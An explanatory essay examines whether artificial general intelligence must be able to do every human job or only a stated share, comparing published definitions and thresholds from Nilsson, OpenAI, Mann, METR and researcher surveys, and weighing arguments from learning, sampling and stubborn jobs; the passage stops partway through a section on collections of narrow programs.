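# Must AGI Be Able to Do Every Human Job, or Only Most of Them?

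## How AGI came to be defined by jobs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with human-level ability across a wide range of work or thought. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that beat people at only one thing, such as chess. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, but under many of the best-known definitions, a system is AGI if it can do the paid jobs people do. These definitions differ on how many jobs it must be able to do and which jobs count.

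Suppose a system can do 95 of every 100 human jobs, each about as well as the people who now hold it, but cannot learn the other five. One answer is that it is not AGI, because a generally intelligent system should be able to learn any job, and any cut-off below all of them is arbitrary. Another is that it is AGI, because a system that can do nearly all human labor is general enough, and people who insist on the last few jobs might refuse to call it AGI more or less indefinitely.

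A system's job coverage is the share of human jobs it could do to an acceptable standard. Under an all-jobs threshold, a system counts as AGI only if it can already do every job or could learn to. A partial threshold requires only a stated share, such as 50% or 90% of jobs.

### Jobs, tasks and learning

A job, or occupation, is a bundle of tasks for which an employer hires one person. A task is a single piece of work within a job. A bookkeeper, for example, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner. The share of tasks a system can do can differ greatly from the share of jobs it can do. If every job consisted of ten tasks, and a system could do nine in each, it would cover 90% of tasks and no complete job. Even a full list of tasks may leave something out, since most jobs also call for agency, relational skills and adapting to change, as jasmi.news' *agi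 (disambiguation)* observes.

Doing a job also differs from being able to learn it. Someone who has never welded may become a good welder with training, and the same might be true of a machine. François Chollet, a computer scientist who designs tests of machine reasoning, bases his account of intelligence on this difference. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) summarizes his argument that developers can get good performance on known tasks by using large amounts of data, but that this performance reveals little about how well the system would handle a new task. A system trained separately for each of 95 jobs might therefore have little chance of learning a 96th.

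A machine may also be able to do work that employers have not yet handed over to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, divides the path from capability to economic effect into three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then goes into widely used products, and later still shows up in productivity or the labor market. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right.

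It also matters whether one system has to do all the work. One program that can do 95 jobs is a different achievement from 95 programs that can do one each, though the economic effect might be similar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares definitions of AGI, allows the job-based kind to be "a system, or collection of systems". Yet people don't usually call a specialized tool AGI, however good it is. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has been better than any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and nobody has ever described it as AGI.

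The standard "as well as a human" is incomplete without specifying which human. Fletcher and Khan note that the comparison might be with the best person at the task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. That choice alone can decide whether a machine passes. Cost can also decide it, since a machine that does a job perfectly at ten times the wage passes some of the published tests and fails others.

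### From "any work" to "most economically valuable work"

People compared machines with workers long before anyone spoke of AGI. In 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed machines that could do "any job that could be done by a human computer", meaning a person employed to do calculations, according to jasmi.news. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon didn't limit his forecast to calculation. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". Five years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). Neither man excluded manual work, and Minsky's list included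 greasing a car.

The ambition to build AGI dates from around the mid-20th century, but the term probably came later. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to that period too, but gives no example from it. A documented early use is in a November 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. His definition appears in *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and to be able to reason with general knowledge. They also had to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Under this second requirement, AGI would have to be able to do nearly every job, since only the word "essentially" allows exceptions.

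jasmi.news credits the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with coining the term in 2002, five years after Gubrud's paper. They certainly did more to spread it. Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a banner for researchers who were dissatisfied with narrow AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the background in Scientific American: after successes such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Goertzel's definition contains nothing about employment. It asks for some self-understanding and self-control, for the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and for the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Other researchers preferred the phrase "human-level AI", among them Nils Nilsson,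 whose "employment test" measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can acceptably perform.

At the start of the century, one definition of AGI covered nearly all human operations, while another was about learning and did not mention jobs. The definition most people now know comes from OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote "most" where Simon had written "any", and counted only economically valuable work. It left out Goertzel's requirement that the system be able to learn what it was not built for.

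According to Science News, the definition of AGI has narrowed in steps. AGI first meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee and fixing cars. Later it meant one that could do whatever a person can do at a computer, and more recently one that could do most of the economically valuable part of that. The usual explanation is that robotics lagged behind computing. Mitchell similarly says that the common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. Researchers had noticed the underlying pattern by 1988, when Moravec's paradox first appeared in print. The paradox is that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. For example, a computer can solve mathematics problems that most people can't, while most robots cannot fold laundry.

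This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Both accounts are short pieces of journalism, and neither cites a document in which someone defining AGI drops physical work and gives robotics as the reason. jasmi.news reports two other explanations. One is that AI companies turned from grand ambitions toward products they could sell, and adopted definitions to match. The other is a complaint that companies have watered down the term to suit their existing models. More than one of these explanations could be true.

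The retreat was also less uniform than the summary suggests. OpenAI's charter doesn't limit the work to what can be done on a computer; readers have added that limit. Broader wordings are also still in use. Fletcher and Khan compare three company statements: Google DeepMind refers to "most cognitive tasks" and OpenAI to most economically valuable work, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 that people often take AGI to mean matching human performance "at all tasks".

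### The published thresholds

Surveys of AI researchers have defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently. In a survey published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In their 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues used it for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about full automation of labor, the point at which every occupation could be fully automated.

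These two terms are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues give the every-task version in their summary and the most-professions version in their chapter on definitions, and they attach the second wording to results from the Grace survey. They also write that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which does not fit a question about what machines *could* do. According to their report, language models drafted most of its text and the human authors reviewed it. The survey's own definitions are the ones to follow.

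Aguilera Briones's paper of June 2026 gives a more precise-looking rule, automating "more than ninety percent of 2025 economic roles", which counts roles that could feasibly be automated, whether or not they have been. Usefully, it fixes the reference list, the set of jobs against which coverage is measured, at a stated date. The rule is clear enough to use, but its origin is harder to establish, and its standing as an established convention is doubtful. Aguilera Briones calls the threshold common in forecasting and risk work, citing the Grace survey, OpenAI's charter and the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. The first two contain different rules. An appendix to the paper cites the RAND report as the source for thresholds of this kind, but that report's chapter on common definitions has no ninety-percent figure, and Sarma and colleagues' own working definition is "most economically valuable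 work".

The 50% figure comes from Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in a July 2025 interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). Mann described an "economic Turing test", which he said he had not invented. An employer tries out an agent in a particular job for one to three months. If the employer decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. To extend the test to the whole economy, Mann imagined a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. He suggested a threshold of "50% of money-weighted jobs", in which jobs that involve more money count for more.

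Mann offered this as a test for "transformative AI", a term he prefers because he finds "AGI" loaded, and said the exact threshold did not matter much. But the podcast's page at Lenny's Newsletter presents the test as one for AGI, which is how it entered the argument about jobs.

Three further definitions leave out physical work. METR counts a system as AGI if it can take over "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including difficult projects that last for months. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (2025) require it to be able to do "most economically useful cognitive work". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring the system to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

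| Source and date | Wording | Share required | Unit counted | Physical work | Standard of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, November 1997, in METR | "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" | Nearly all | Phase of an operation that needs human intelligence | In | Usable where a human would otherwise be needed |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom, 2016 | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Most | Profession | Not stated | Typical human |
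| OpenAI's charter, April 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Most | Economically valuable work | Not stated | Better than humans; which humans is not stated |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Unaided machines can do every task (paraphrase) | All | Task | In | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor, same survey | Every occupation could be fully automated (paraphrase) | All | Occupation | In | Better and cheaper than human workers |
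| METR, undated | "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level" | Vast majority | Work | Out | Expert |
| Mann, July 2025, in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* | "50% of money-weighted jobs" | 50% | Job, weighted by money | Not stated | An employer hires it after a trial |
| RAND Europe, December 2025 | "most economically useful cognitive work" | Most | Cognitive work | Out | Equal to humans or better |
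| Aguilera Briones, June 2026 | "more than ninety percent of 2025 economic roles" | Over 90% | Economic role | Not stated | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation (paraphrase) | All | Occupation | Mainly physical jobs out | Better than a 90th-percentile professional |

The system in the opening example, which can do 95 of every 100 jobs, would satisfy the ninety-percent rule if the jobs on the list were those of 2025. It would not meet the standard of full automation of labor. It would pass Mann's test unless the five missing jobs accounted for more than half of all pay. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's charter, it would fail regardless of how many jobs it covered, because the charter requires it to outperform the people who now do the work and it only equals them.

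## The case for requiring every job

The easiest starting point for arguing that AGI must be able to do every job is Nils Nilsson's 2005 paper, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had worked in AI for decades by then. He thought his colleagues were putting too much effort into specialized tools and too little into machines with as wide a range of abilities as a person.

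### The employment test

In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Nilsson wanted to replace it with the employment test, which AI programs pass if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (reprinted by the Foresight Institute). If machines could do 300 of the 1,500 jobs on a list "acceptably", they would be a fifth of the way to human-level AI.

He illustrated the test with 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs according to the slides for his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His sample includes financial examiner, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), his history of the field, Nilsson explained that he meant every kind of paid work, "from skilled and unskilled labor to managerial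 and office work".

Taken literally, the test would require machines to be doing these jobs already. Nilsson later changed the question to "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes this revision in a footnote. It was written by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Part of Nilsson's reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. No employer will automate a job that no longer exists, even if a machine could do it. The revised test also doesn't depend on whether employers choose to automate.

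Nilsson was not consistent about how many jobs an AI must be able to do. The abstract of the same paper claims only that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes this sentence for Nilsson in its list of definitions. Ben Goertzel reads him the same way in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), saying that an AI has human-level general intelligence once it has made people obsolete in most practical matters. When an interviewer later asked Nilsson when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, he recast the question as when machines could do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people, and gave even odds of that by 2050. The encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* requires only a single economically important job.

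Elsewhere Nilsson was much stricter. In *The Future of Work*, a magazine essay on automation and unemployment, he wrote that once true human-level AI exists, machines will be able to do every task that people can. In the 2005 paper, he expected some colleagues to call the employment test "far too difficult" because nobody could ever automate all of those jobs. He would reply by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things."

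### The argument from learning

In the 2005 paper, Nilsson also proposed that researchers build "educable" systems, which could learn "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform", rather than a separate machine for each job on the list. Developers would start with a system that had minimal, although extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning, and would then teach it. In his history, he traces the idea to Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers simulate a child's mind and educate it, and to Minsky, who advised in 1961 giving a learning system problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

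An educable system doesn't need every skill built in. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) expected general programs to use specialized programs as tools, much as people do, and he called such systems "habile". A habile system doing bookkeeping doesn't have to be good at long division if it can learn to use a spreadsheet.

The employment test by itself requires only that people know how to build machines that can do each job, so 1,500 unrelated machines would pass. Muehlhauser explains why many people wouldn't accept such a collection as AGI. He imagines a "Kludge AI" that researchers make by bolting together the best specialized programs. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, and it can't necessarily apply what it has learned in one field to another.

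Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted Nilsson's goal for their own research plan and used IBM's Watson as an example. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, but to move it into insurance or call-center support, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on someone whenever they face a new sort of task. The first requirement on their list for AGI is that it handle new tasks without reprogramming.

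Together, the employment test and the demand for educability give an argument for the all-jobs threshold:

1. General intelligence is a capacity to learn, as opposed to a stock of things already learned.
2. Jobs are among the things people learn.
3. If a system cannot learn a job that people can learn, it lacks a capacity that people have.
4. Any threshold below 100% therefore excuses a missing capacity, and the idea of general intelligence gives no reason to excuse five missing jobs rather than one or fifty.

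The first premise is plausible, and it explains why Watson wasn't AGI. But a capacity to learn can be broad and still have limits. Turing's universal machine, the theoretical model of the modern computer, can be programmed to do the work of any other computing machine. Nilsson's lecture slides quote Turing's remark that "a single one will suffice." A machine that could imitate all but five of the others would not be universal. If general intelligence worked the same way, 100% would be the only sensible threshold.

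Turing's universality probably doesn't extend to learning jobs. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop is already universal in Turing's sense, but it can't do any job on Nilsson's list until somebody writes the program. An educable system has to acquire the program through teaching and practice, and Turing's result does not imply that a system able to acquire 95 such programs could acquire the other five. So the first premise supports requiring AGI to do a broad range of jobs, but requiring it to do every job needs a further argument.

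The second premise is true but incomplete. The Foresight Institute's post points out that the average person could do some jobs on Nilsson's list immediately, while others take special training and years of experience. But people also learn to do many things that nobody pays them for. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes the employment test for leaving out unpaid work, such as the unseen digital tasks that people tend to do without pay. Nilsson could accept this criticism, because he described jobs as only some of the things a human-level machine should be able to do, and doing them as the minimum that human-level AI implies. The criticism is a bigger problem for the fourth step. If the threshold should be 100% because that leaves out nothing people can learn, a list of paid jobs is already too short.

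### Bodies, licenses and practice

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is too strong as stated. A system might fail to learn a job for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence.

A machine might be unable to do a job because it lacks a body. A language model running on a server can't carry shingles up a ladder for a roofer, but neither can someone with paralyzed arms and legs, and nobody takes that as a sign of low intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly points out that some criteria for AGI presuppose a robot, such as the coffee test, which requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Whether a machine fails for lack of a body matters a lot for a claim about its intelligence, but it hardly mattered for Nilsson's original purpose. He wanted machines to do all human tasks, "cognitive as well as physical", so if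 nobody had built a good enough robot, the roofer's helper was still a job that machines couldn't do.

Having a person operate the robot by remote control can help show whether a failure comes from the system or the robot. If the person can use the robot to carry shingles and the system still can't after plenty of practice, the robot isn't the problem. If neither can do it, the robot's design is at fault. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the person has had decades of practice at moving around in the world. But supporters of the all-jobs view can reply that moving around is also something people learn.

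Marriage counselors often need a license, and a legislature could refuse to license a machine however good its counseling was. Nilsson's move from requiring automation to requiring the capability to automate solves most of this problem, because the refusal wouldn't be evidence of what the machine could do. Some jobs may depend more deeply on the worker being human, which is a reason to consider leaving them off the list.

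A system might also fail at a job because it never had a proper chance to learn it. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on an online forum, describes how exam results fail to change the minds of either side. If the machine scores badly, its supporters complain that it had no time to prepare, and that a human student would do as badly if someone switched the curriculum. If it scores well, the skeptics answer that its programmers hired experts and built a "brittle facade" of knowledge. The same could happen with jobs. Much of what a small-engine repairer knows is probably not written down, so a system that had only read about engines might fail at the job even if it could learn it.

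A fair trial would give the system roughly what an apprentice gets: manuals, tools, supervised practice and someone to correct its mistakes. It would also need to limit the amount of practice, because otherwise a defender of the system could always say that it would have succeeded with more. If an apprentice can learn the trade from 50 engines and the system needs 50,000, it isn't obvious that the system can learn the job in the relevant sense. Measures of learning efficiency exist partly to settle such cases.

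If a system has a suitable robot, faces no licensing barrier, and still can't learn a job after a long apprenticeship, it seems to lack something people have. That gap may be narrow. A person with no sense of smell can't become a perfumer but is no less generally intelligent. A system that fails at five jobs out of 100 might have a gap of that kind, or a much broader weakness, such as being unable to keep track of a client's affairs over several months. A broad weakness would probably cause trouble in many of the other 95 jobs too, so a short list of failures is some evidence that the gap is narrow. However, the five jobs might also be the ones that most depend on a general ability in which the system is weak.

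A supporter of the all-jobs threshold can reply that the person who can't smell lacks a sense, not the ability to learn, and that engineers could give the machine a chemical sensor. If they supplied every sense and limb that human workers have and the system still couldn't learn the job, a missing sense or limb couldn't explain the failure. This version of the third premise is much easier to defend. It also makes the threshold harder to apply, because nobody can tell from a list of the jobs a system does today whether it meets the threshold.

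### Whether any lower number is arbitrary

The fourth step of the argument from learning is right that no particular number below 100% follows from the meaning of "general intelligence", but this doesn't rule out a lower threshold. There is no important difference between 94% and 95%, just as there is none between the day before someone's 18th birthday and the day itself. Many countries still treat people as adults from 18, and the arbitrariness of that age is no reason to raise it to the oldest age anyone has reached. Someone who wants a lower threshold for AGI needs to say what the threshold is for and defend a number that suits that purpose.

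Requiring every job doesn't remove arbitrary choices either, because someone still has to decide how well the system must do each job. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* reports that analysts who estimate automation commonly divide a job into tasks and count the whole job as replaceable once the share that computers can do passes "a somewhat arbitrary performance threshold". If a supporter of the all-jobs threshold refuses to accept 95% of jobs but counts a job as done when the system can do 95% of its tasks, the cut-off has only moved from jobs to tasks. Nilsson's word "acceptably" leaves that standard open. The most natural choice is the standard employers apply to the people who now do the job, who usually keep it even though they make mistakes and sometimes need help.

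### An exam for every job

A more familiar objection is that no human could pass the employment test. Muehlhauser raised it himself in 2013, while trying to make the test precise. He had compared four possible definitions of AGI, in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty: a version of the Turing test, the coffee test, a robot that earns a university degree, and Nilsson's employment test. He leaned toward the last, and suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and preparing a vocational exam for each. For truck driving, the exam could be the written and driving tests that Americans take for a commercial driver's license.

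Exams of this kind may measure machines badly. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns in a chapter for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, that vocational and educational tests were developed to distinguish between people or to assess a person's fitness for something. Such tests can leave out anything their designers could take for granted in a human. A driving examiner, for example, doesn't need to check that the candidate knows what a child is. A machine might therefore pass an exam while lacking an ability that the exam doesn't test. Another chapter, in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, concludes that human tests can't directly measure the abilities of AI systems, although designers could adapt some elements. A trial period in the job would provide better evidence but cost much more.

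Requiring a pass in every job also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a system can do all 1,500 jobs but has a 0.1% chance of failing any given exam through bad luck. If these failures are independent, its chance of passing every exam is 0.999^1500, or about 22%. Allowing one retake per exam would raise that to over 99.8%. An examiner who required every job would therefore have to allow retakes to avoid failing most of the systems that can do them all.

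Testing a sample of jobs would take less work than testing all of them. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to make the idea of AGI more specific, he picked two applications and said he could just as well have chosen others. It would be better to test many more than two, and to choose them at random after the system is finished, so that its developers can't prepare for them. If the system can't do 5% of the jobs on a list of 1,500, a random sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one that it can't do. If it can't do 1% of them, the sample needs to be about 270 jobs for the same chance. A sample can therefore refute a claim of complete coverage fairly quickly, but confirming the claim would require testing every job on the list.

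### Which human a machine has to match

Muehlhauser admitted that his exams were "a bit 'unfair'", because he doubted that any single human could pass them for a long list of jobs. But he thought many unusually skilled people could pass "all or nearly all" of the exams if they spent a lifetime training each skill. A machine with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need to sleep could presumably train itself much more quickly.

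Muehlhauser's comparison allows a lifetime for each skill, so his imaginary candidate would need 1,500 lifetimes to learn 1,500 jobs. Even then he claims only "all or nearly all", which is slightly weaker than requiring every job. It also isn't clear that more time would be enough. Adams and colleagues note that one person's skill is often much higher in some fields than in others. Someone who is bad at music after ten years of lessons may still be bad at it after fifty.

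Greater memory and speed might let a machine learn every job, which no person can do, but that doesn't justify requiring it to. A system that learned exactly as well as a very capable person, with the same memory and speed, would fail the requirement simply because it would run out of time long before it had learned every job.

"Human-level" can refer to three different standards, and separating them makes the objection easier to judge. One is the average person. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines human-level AI as at least as intelligent as the average or typical human. The average person probably couldn't learn some jobs, such as research mathematician or opera singer, so a machine that matched the average person in every respect would be human-level by this definition but fail an all-jobs threshold.

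Another standard is what one gifted person could learn in a lifetime. If each job took two years to learn, she could learn 25 in a fifty-year working life, under 2% of a list of 1,500. She might have been able to learn any single job an examiner chose, but it would not follow that she could learn all of them, which would take far more time and memory. The argument from learning supports only the claim that she could learn any single job.

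The last standard, humanity as a whole, is the one the all-jobs threshold needs. People collectively do every job on the list, because it includes only jobs that people do. Nilsson's reply to his colleagues depends on using "humans" in this collective sense, since no individual does all of those jobs.

Software can be copied, which seems a better answer than Muehlhauser's to the objection that it is unfair to hold one machine to the standard of eight billion people. Developers could make 1,500 copies of a single system and send each one to learn a different job, much as children born with broadly similar brains grow up to be dentists and roofers. No copy would need a superhuman memory or have to learn faster than an apprentice. As long as all the copies start out the same and nobody reprograms them along the way, their success would show that one learner could have learned any of the jobs.

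The argument from learning still sets a standard above that of any individual. Humanity covers all the jobs partly because people have different talents, an advantage that identical copies of a machine would lack. Nearly everyone also agrees that individual people are generally intelligent, though most of them could never learn to be opera singers. If that is right, general intelligence can't require the ability to learn every job. A supporter of the all-jobs threshold can avoid this objection by dropping the claim about general intelligence and using "AGI" as the name for a machine that matches the range of the whole species. That is a coherent milestone, and 100% is the natural threshold for it. A system that can do 95 of every 100 jobs would fall short if its copies, with suitable bodies and a fair apprenticeship, still couldn't learn the other five.

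## The case for accepting most jobs

In an online forum discussion about how to define AGI, one writer recalled asking a professor for a test that would convince even a skeptic if a system passed it, and would show that the system was probably not AGI if it failed. The professor said that an AI would definitely be AGI if it could replace more than half of all the jobs humans can currently do. He reasoned that an average human can do an average number of jobs after a finite period of training, and that an AGI should be no different. The writer admitted to having forgotten how the conversation went and made up most of the details, so the professor may not have put it this way. The argument is still worth examining because it tries to derive a partial threshold from what ordinary people can do.

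### What an average person could learn

The writer thought the professor's test was too hard because no one has ever been able to do more than half of all human jobs, let alone do that many better than the average worker. A superintelligence would therefore pass the test, but a machine only as intelligent as a person would fail it.

One reader disagreed. This reader was confident they could do more than half of human jobs, though not all at once, if they had about three weeks of training and understood every human language. Many people work as cashiers, administrative staff or assembly-line workers, and those jobs don't take long to learn. Another reader replied that the claim is probably true if it means the jobs held by half of all workers, but doubtful if it means half of the distinct occupations in an official classification.

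Those two readers could both be right, since a few common occupations employ many people. But neither offered evidence, and three weeks seems far too short to train an electrician or a nurse. Even at three weeks per job, learning 750 of the 1,500 jobs on a list like Nilsson's would take about 43 years. The confident reader's claim is therefore best understood as about learning any one of those jobs, chosen by someone else, rather than all of them in turn.

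A bigger problem with the professor's argument, which nobody in the discussion raised, is that the number of jobs an average person could learn isn't necessarily half the total. Matching a person who could learn 400 of the 1,500 jobs would mean a threshold of about 27%, while 1,200 jobs would make it 80%. The argument supports a threshold equal to the share of jobs an average person could learn, and nobody in the discussion knew that share.

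If the average person counts as generally intelligent without being able to learn every job, there is a good case for saying the same of a system that could learn as many jobs about as quickly. The forum essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* similarly criticizes definitions that require a machine to do anything a human can do on a computer. Because people's abilities vary so much, a machine would have to match the best person at every task to meet that requirement, not just a normal person.

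However, a machine and a person could each be able to learn half of all jobs, but not the same half. Because of Moravec's paradox, the machine might learn to be an accountant and a patent lawyer but never learn to wash dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen, which most people could do. Readers will disagree about whether this machine is as general as a person and merely has different strengths, or lacks something basic, and counting jobs can't settle that disagreement.

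### One stubborn job

A better argument for a partial threshold is that, if AGI must be able to do every job, a single job could keep a system from qualifying for decades. Suppose that by 2040 a system can do 1,499 of the 1,500 jobs on a list, but it can't tune pianos until 2090. Under an all-jobs threshold, people could truthfully say for fifty years that AGI didn't exist, although a machine could do the work of almost everyone with a job.

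Let T₁, …, T₁₅₀₀ be the dates on which the system becomes able to do each of 1,500 jobs. The all-jobs threshold sets the date of AGI at the latest of these, max(T₁, …, T₁₅₀₀). A 90% threshold sets it at the date when the system can do 1,350 of them. If the piano tuner's job is the last, moving its date from 2090 to 2190 delays AGI by a century under the all-jobs threshold but has no effect under the 90% threshold.

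The longer the list of jobs, the more likely it is that machines will be unable to do at least one of them. Suppose each of the 1,500 jobs has a 1% chance of still being beyond machines fifty years from now. The expected share of jobs that machines can do is then 99%. If the chances are independent, the probability that machines can do every job is 0.99^1500, or about one in 3.5 million. In reality they aren't independent, because jobs share many skills and an advance that helps with one usually helps with others. At the opposite extreme, where machines can do either all the jobs or none, the probability that they can do every job is 99%. The truth is probably between these extremes, but even moderate independence makes it much less likely that machines can do every job than that they can do 99% of them.

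The wait could also be endless. If people keep inventing jobs and the list isn't fixed at a stated date, there may always be one that machines haven't learned yet. The forum writer's list of definitions included one, apparently as a joke, under which no machine could qualify because silicon would never be general enough. Nobody who supports an all-jobs threshold intends that, but the threshold might have the same result if a skeptic could always point to one more job.

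People usually ask about AGI because they want to know about its possible effects. METR's briefing, for example, discusses AGI because it might lead to things like faster medical research, lower wages, help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. A system could do all of this without being able to do every job, such as tuning pianos. METR also warns that the dangers could appear to a lesser degree before AGI. A government that waited to prepare until machines could do every job would probably be too late for most of these dangers.

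The forum writer also noticed that two people can expect the same events over the next few years and still give different dates for AGI, because one already applies the term to existing systems and the other wouldn't apply it even to a machine that could do everything a human can. An all-jobs threshold creates a milder version of this problem. Someone who hears "AGI in 2090" might reasonably conclude that most jobs are safe until then, even if the forecaster expects most of them to be automated much earlier.

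Supporters of the all-jobs threshold can reasonably answer that a system that does 99% of jobs could be called "transformative AI", the term Mann prefers, while "AGI" keeps its stricter meaning. A 90% threshold would be no use to someone who wants to know whether there will be any work left that only people can do. To this extent the dispute is about words. But the term "AGI" already appears in company missions, forecasts and, until recently, at least one very large contract, so the choice of threshold can have consequences even if it changes nothing about the machines.

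The argument from stubborn jobs gives a reason to excuse only a handful of jobs, so it supports a threshold of perhaps 98% or 99%. Anyone who prefers 50% needs a different argument, such as the comparison with an average person or a practical concern about when the labor market will change.

### Fixing the number in advance

Any threshold, such as 90% of jobs, is a convention, like an age of majority, and the most suitable one depends on who is using it. An official planning for unemployment might want a warning at 20%. A threshold of 50% has some appeal as the point at which machines could do the majority of work, while 90% or 99% is closer to what people mean by "nearly all". Since no single threshold can serve all these purposes, publishing the percentage of jobs machines can do is more informative. A threshold is still necessary when someone needs a yes or no, for instance to resolve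 a bet, apply a law or end a payment.

How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the speed of progress. If coverage rises by 20 percentage points a year, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% delays AGI by two years. If it rises by one point a year, the same move delays AGI by forty years. Mann's remark that the exact threshold doesn't matter much is therefore reasonable for someone who expects rapid progress, but much less so for someone who doesn't.

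A convention works only if people settle it before they see the results. They have to fix the percentage, the reference list and the standard for doing a job acceptably, since changing any one of them can reverse the verdict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have done nearly the opposite with another of the company's goals. They want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they plan to "define what that means" at that point. They could then choose a definition that fits whatever they have built, which makes the goal hard to miss.

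People also need to say when a result is close to the threshold. Suppose an examiner tests a system on 400 jobs drawn at random from a long list, and it can do 352 of them, or 88%. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the system's true coverage is probably between 85% and 91%. The examiner should report that the system can do about 88% of jobs and that it's unclear whether it has passed a 90% threshold. If it can do 380 of the 400, the likely range is 93% to 97%, and it has passed. Being able to confirm a pass by sampling is a practical advantage over the all-jobs threshold, which no sample can confirm.

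Reporting the share of jobs a system can do would also make an all-jobs threshold less misleading. The public would learn most of what it needs to know from a statement like "Not AGI, but it can do 99.9% of jobs." Much of the damage described in the previous section comes from announcing whether a system is AGI without giving that percentage.

One reader in the forum discussion wanted to ask the same forecasters about several definitions of AGI, in questions that differed only in the definition. This would show how much of the disagreement about dates comes from the definitions. It might also expose contradictions in the forecasts, such as expecting machines to be able to do 90% of jobs sooner than 50% of the same jobs.

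Another way to avoid relying on a single arbitrary line is to draw several. METR describes a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind that divides AGI into five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled humans at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled human. Fletcher and Khan like that this scheme separates a system's performance from its generality and treats AGI as a path, but they add that it doesn't settle which tasks should count or how to sample them. The four boundaries between the levels are also still arbitrary, though each matters less than a single line would.

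### One system that learns

Another objection to partial thresholds is that a collection of narrow programs could pass. If a company built 1,400 programs, each for a different job on a list of 1,500, they would cover 93% of the jobs and count as AGI under Aguilera Briones's rule. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because 1,500 such programs would pass Nilsson's employment test too.

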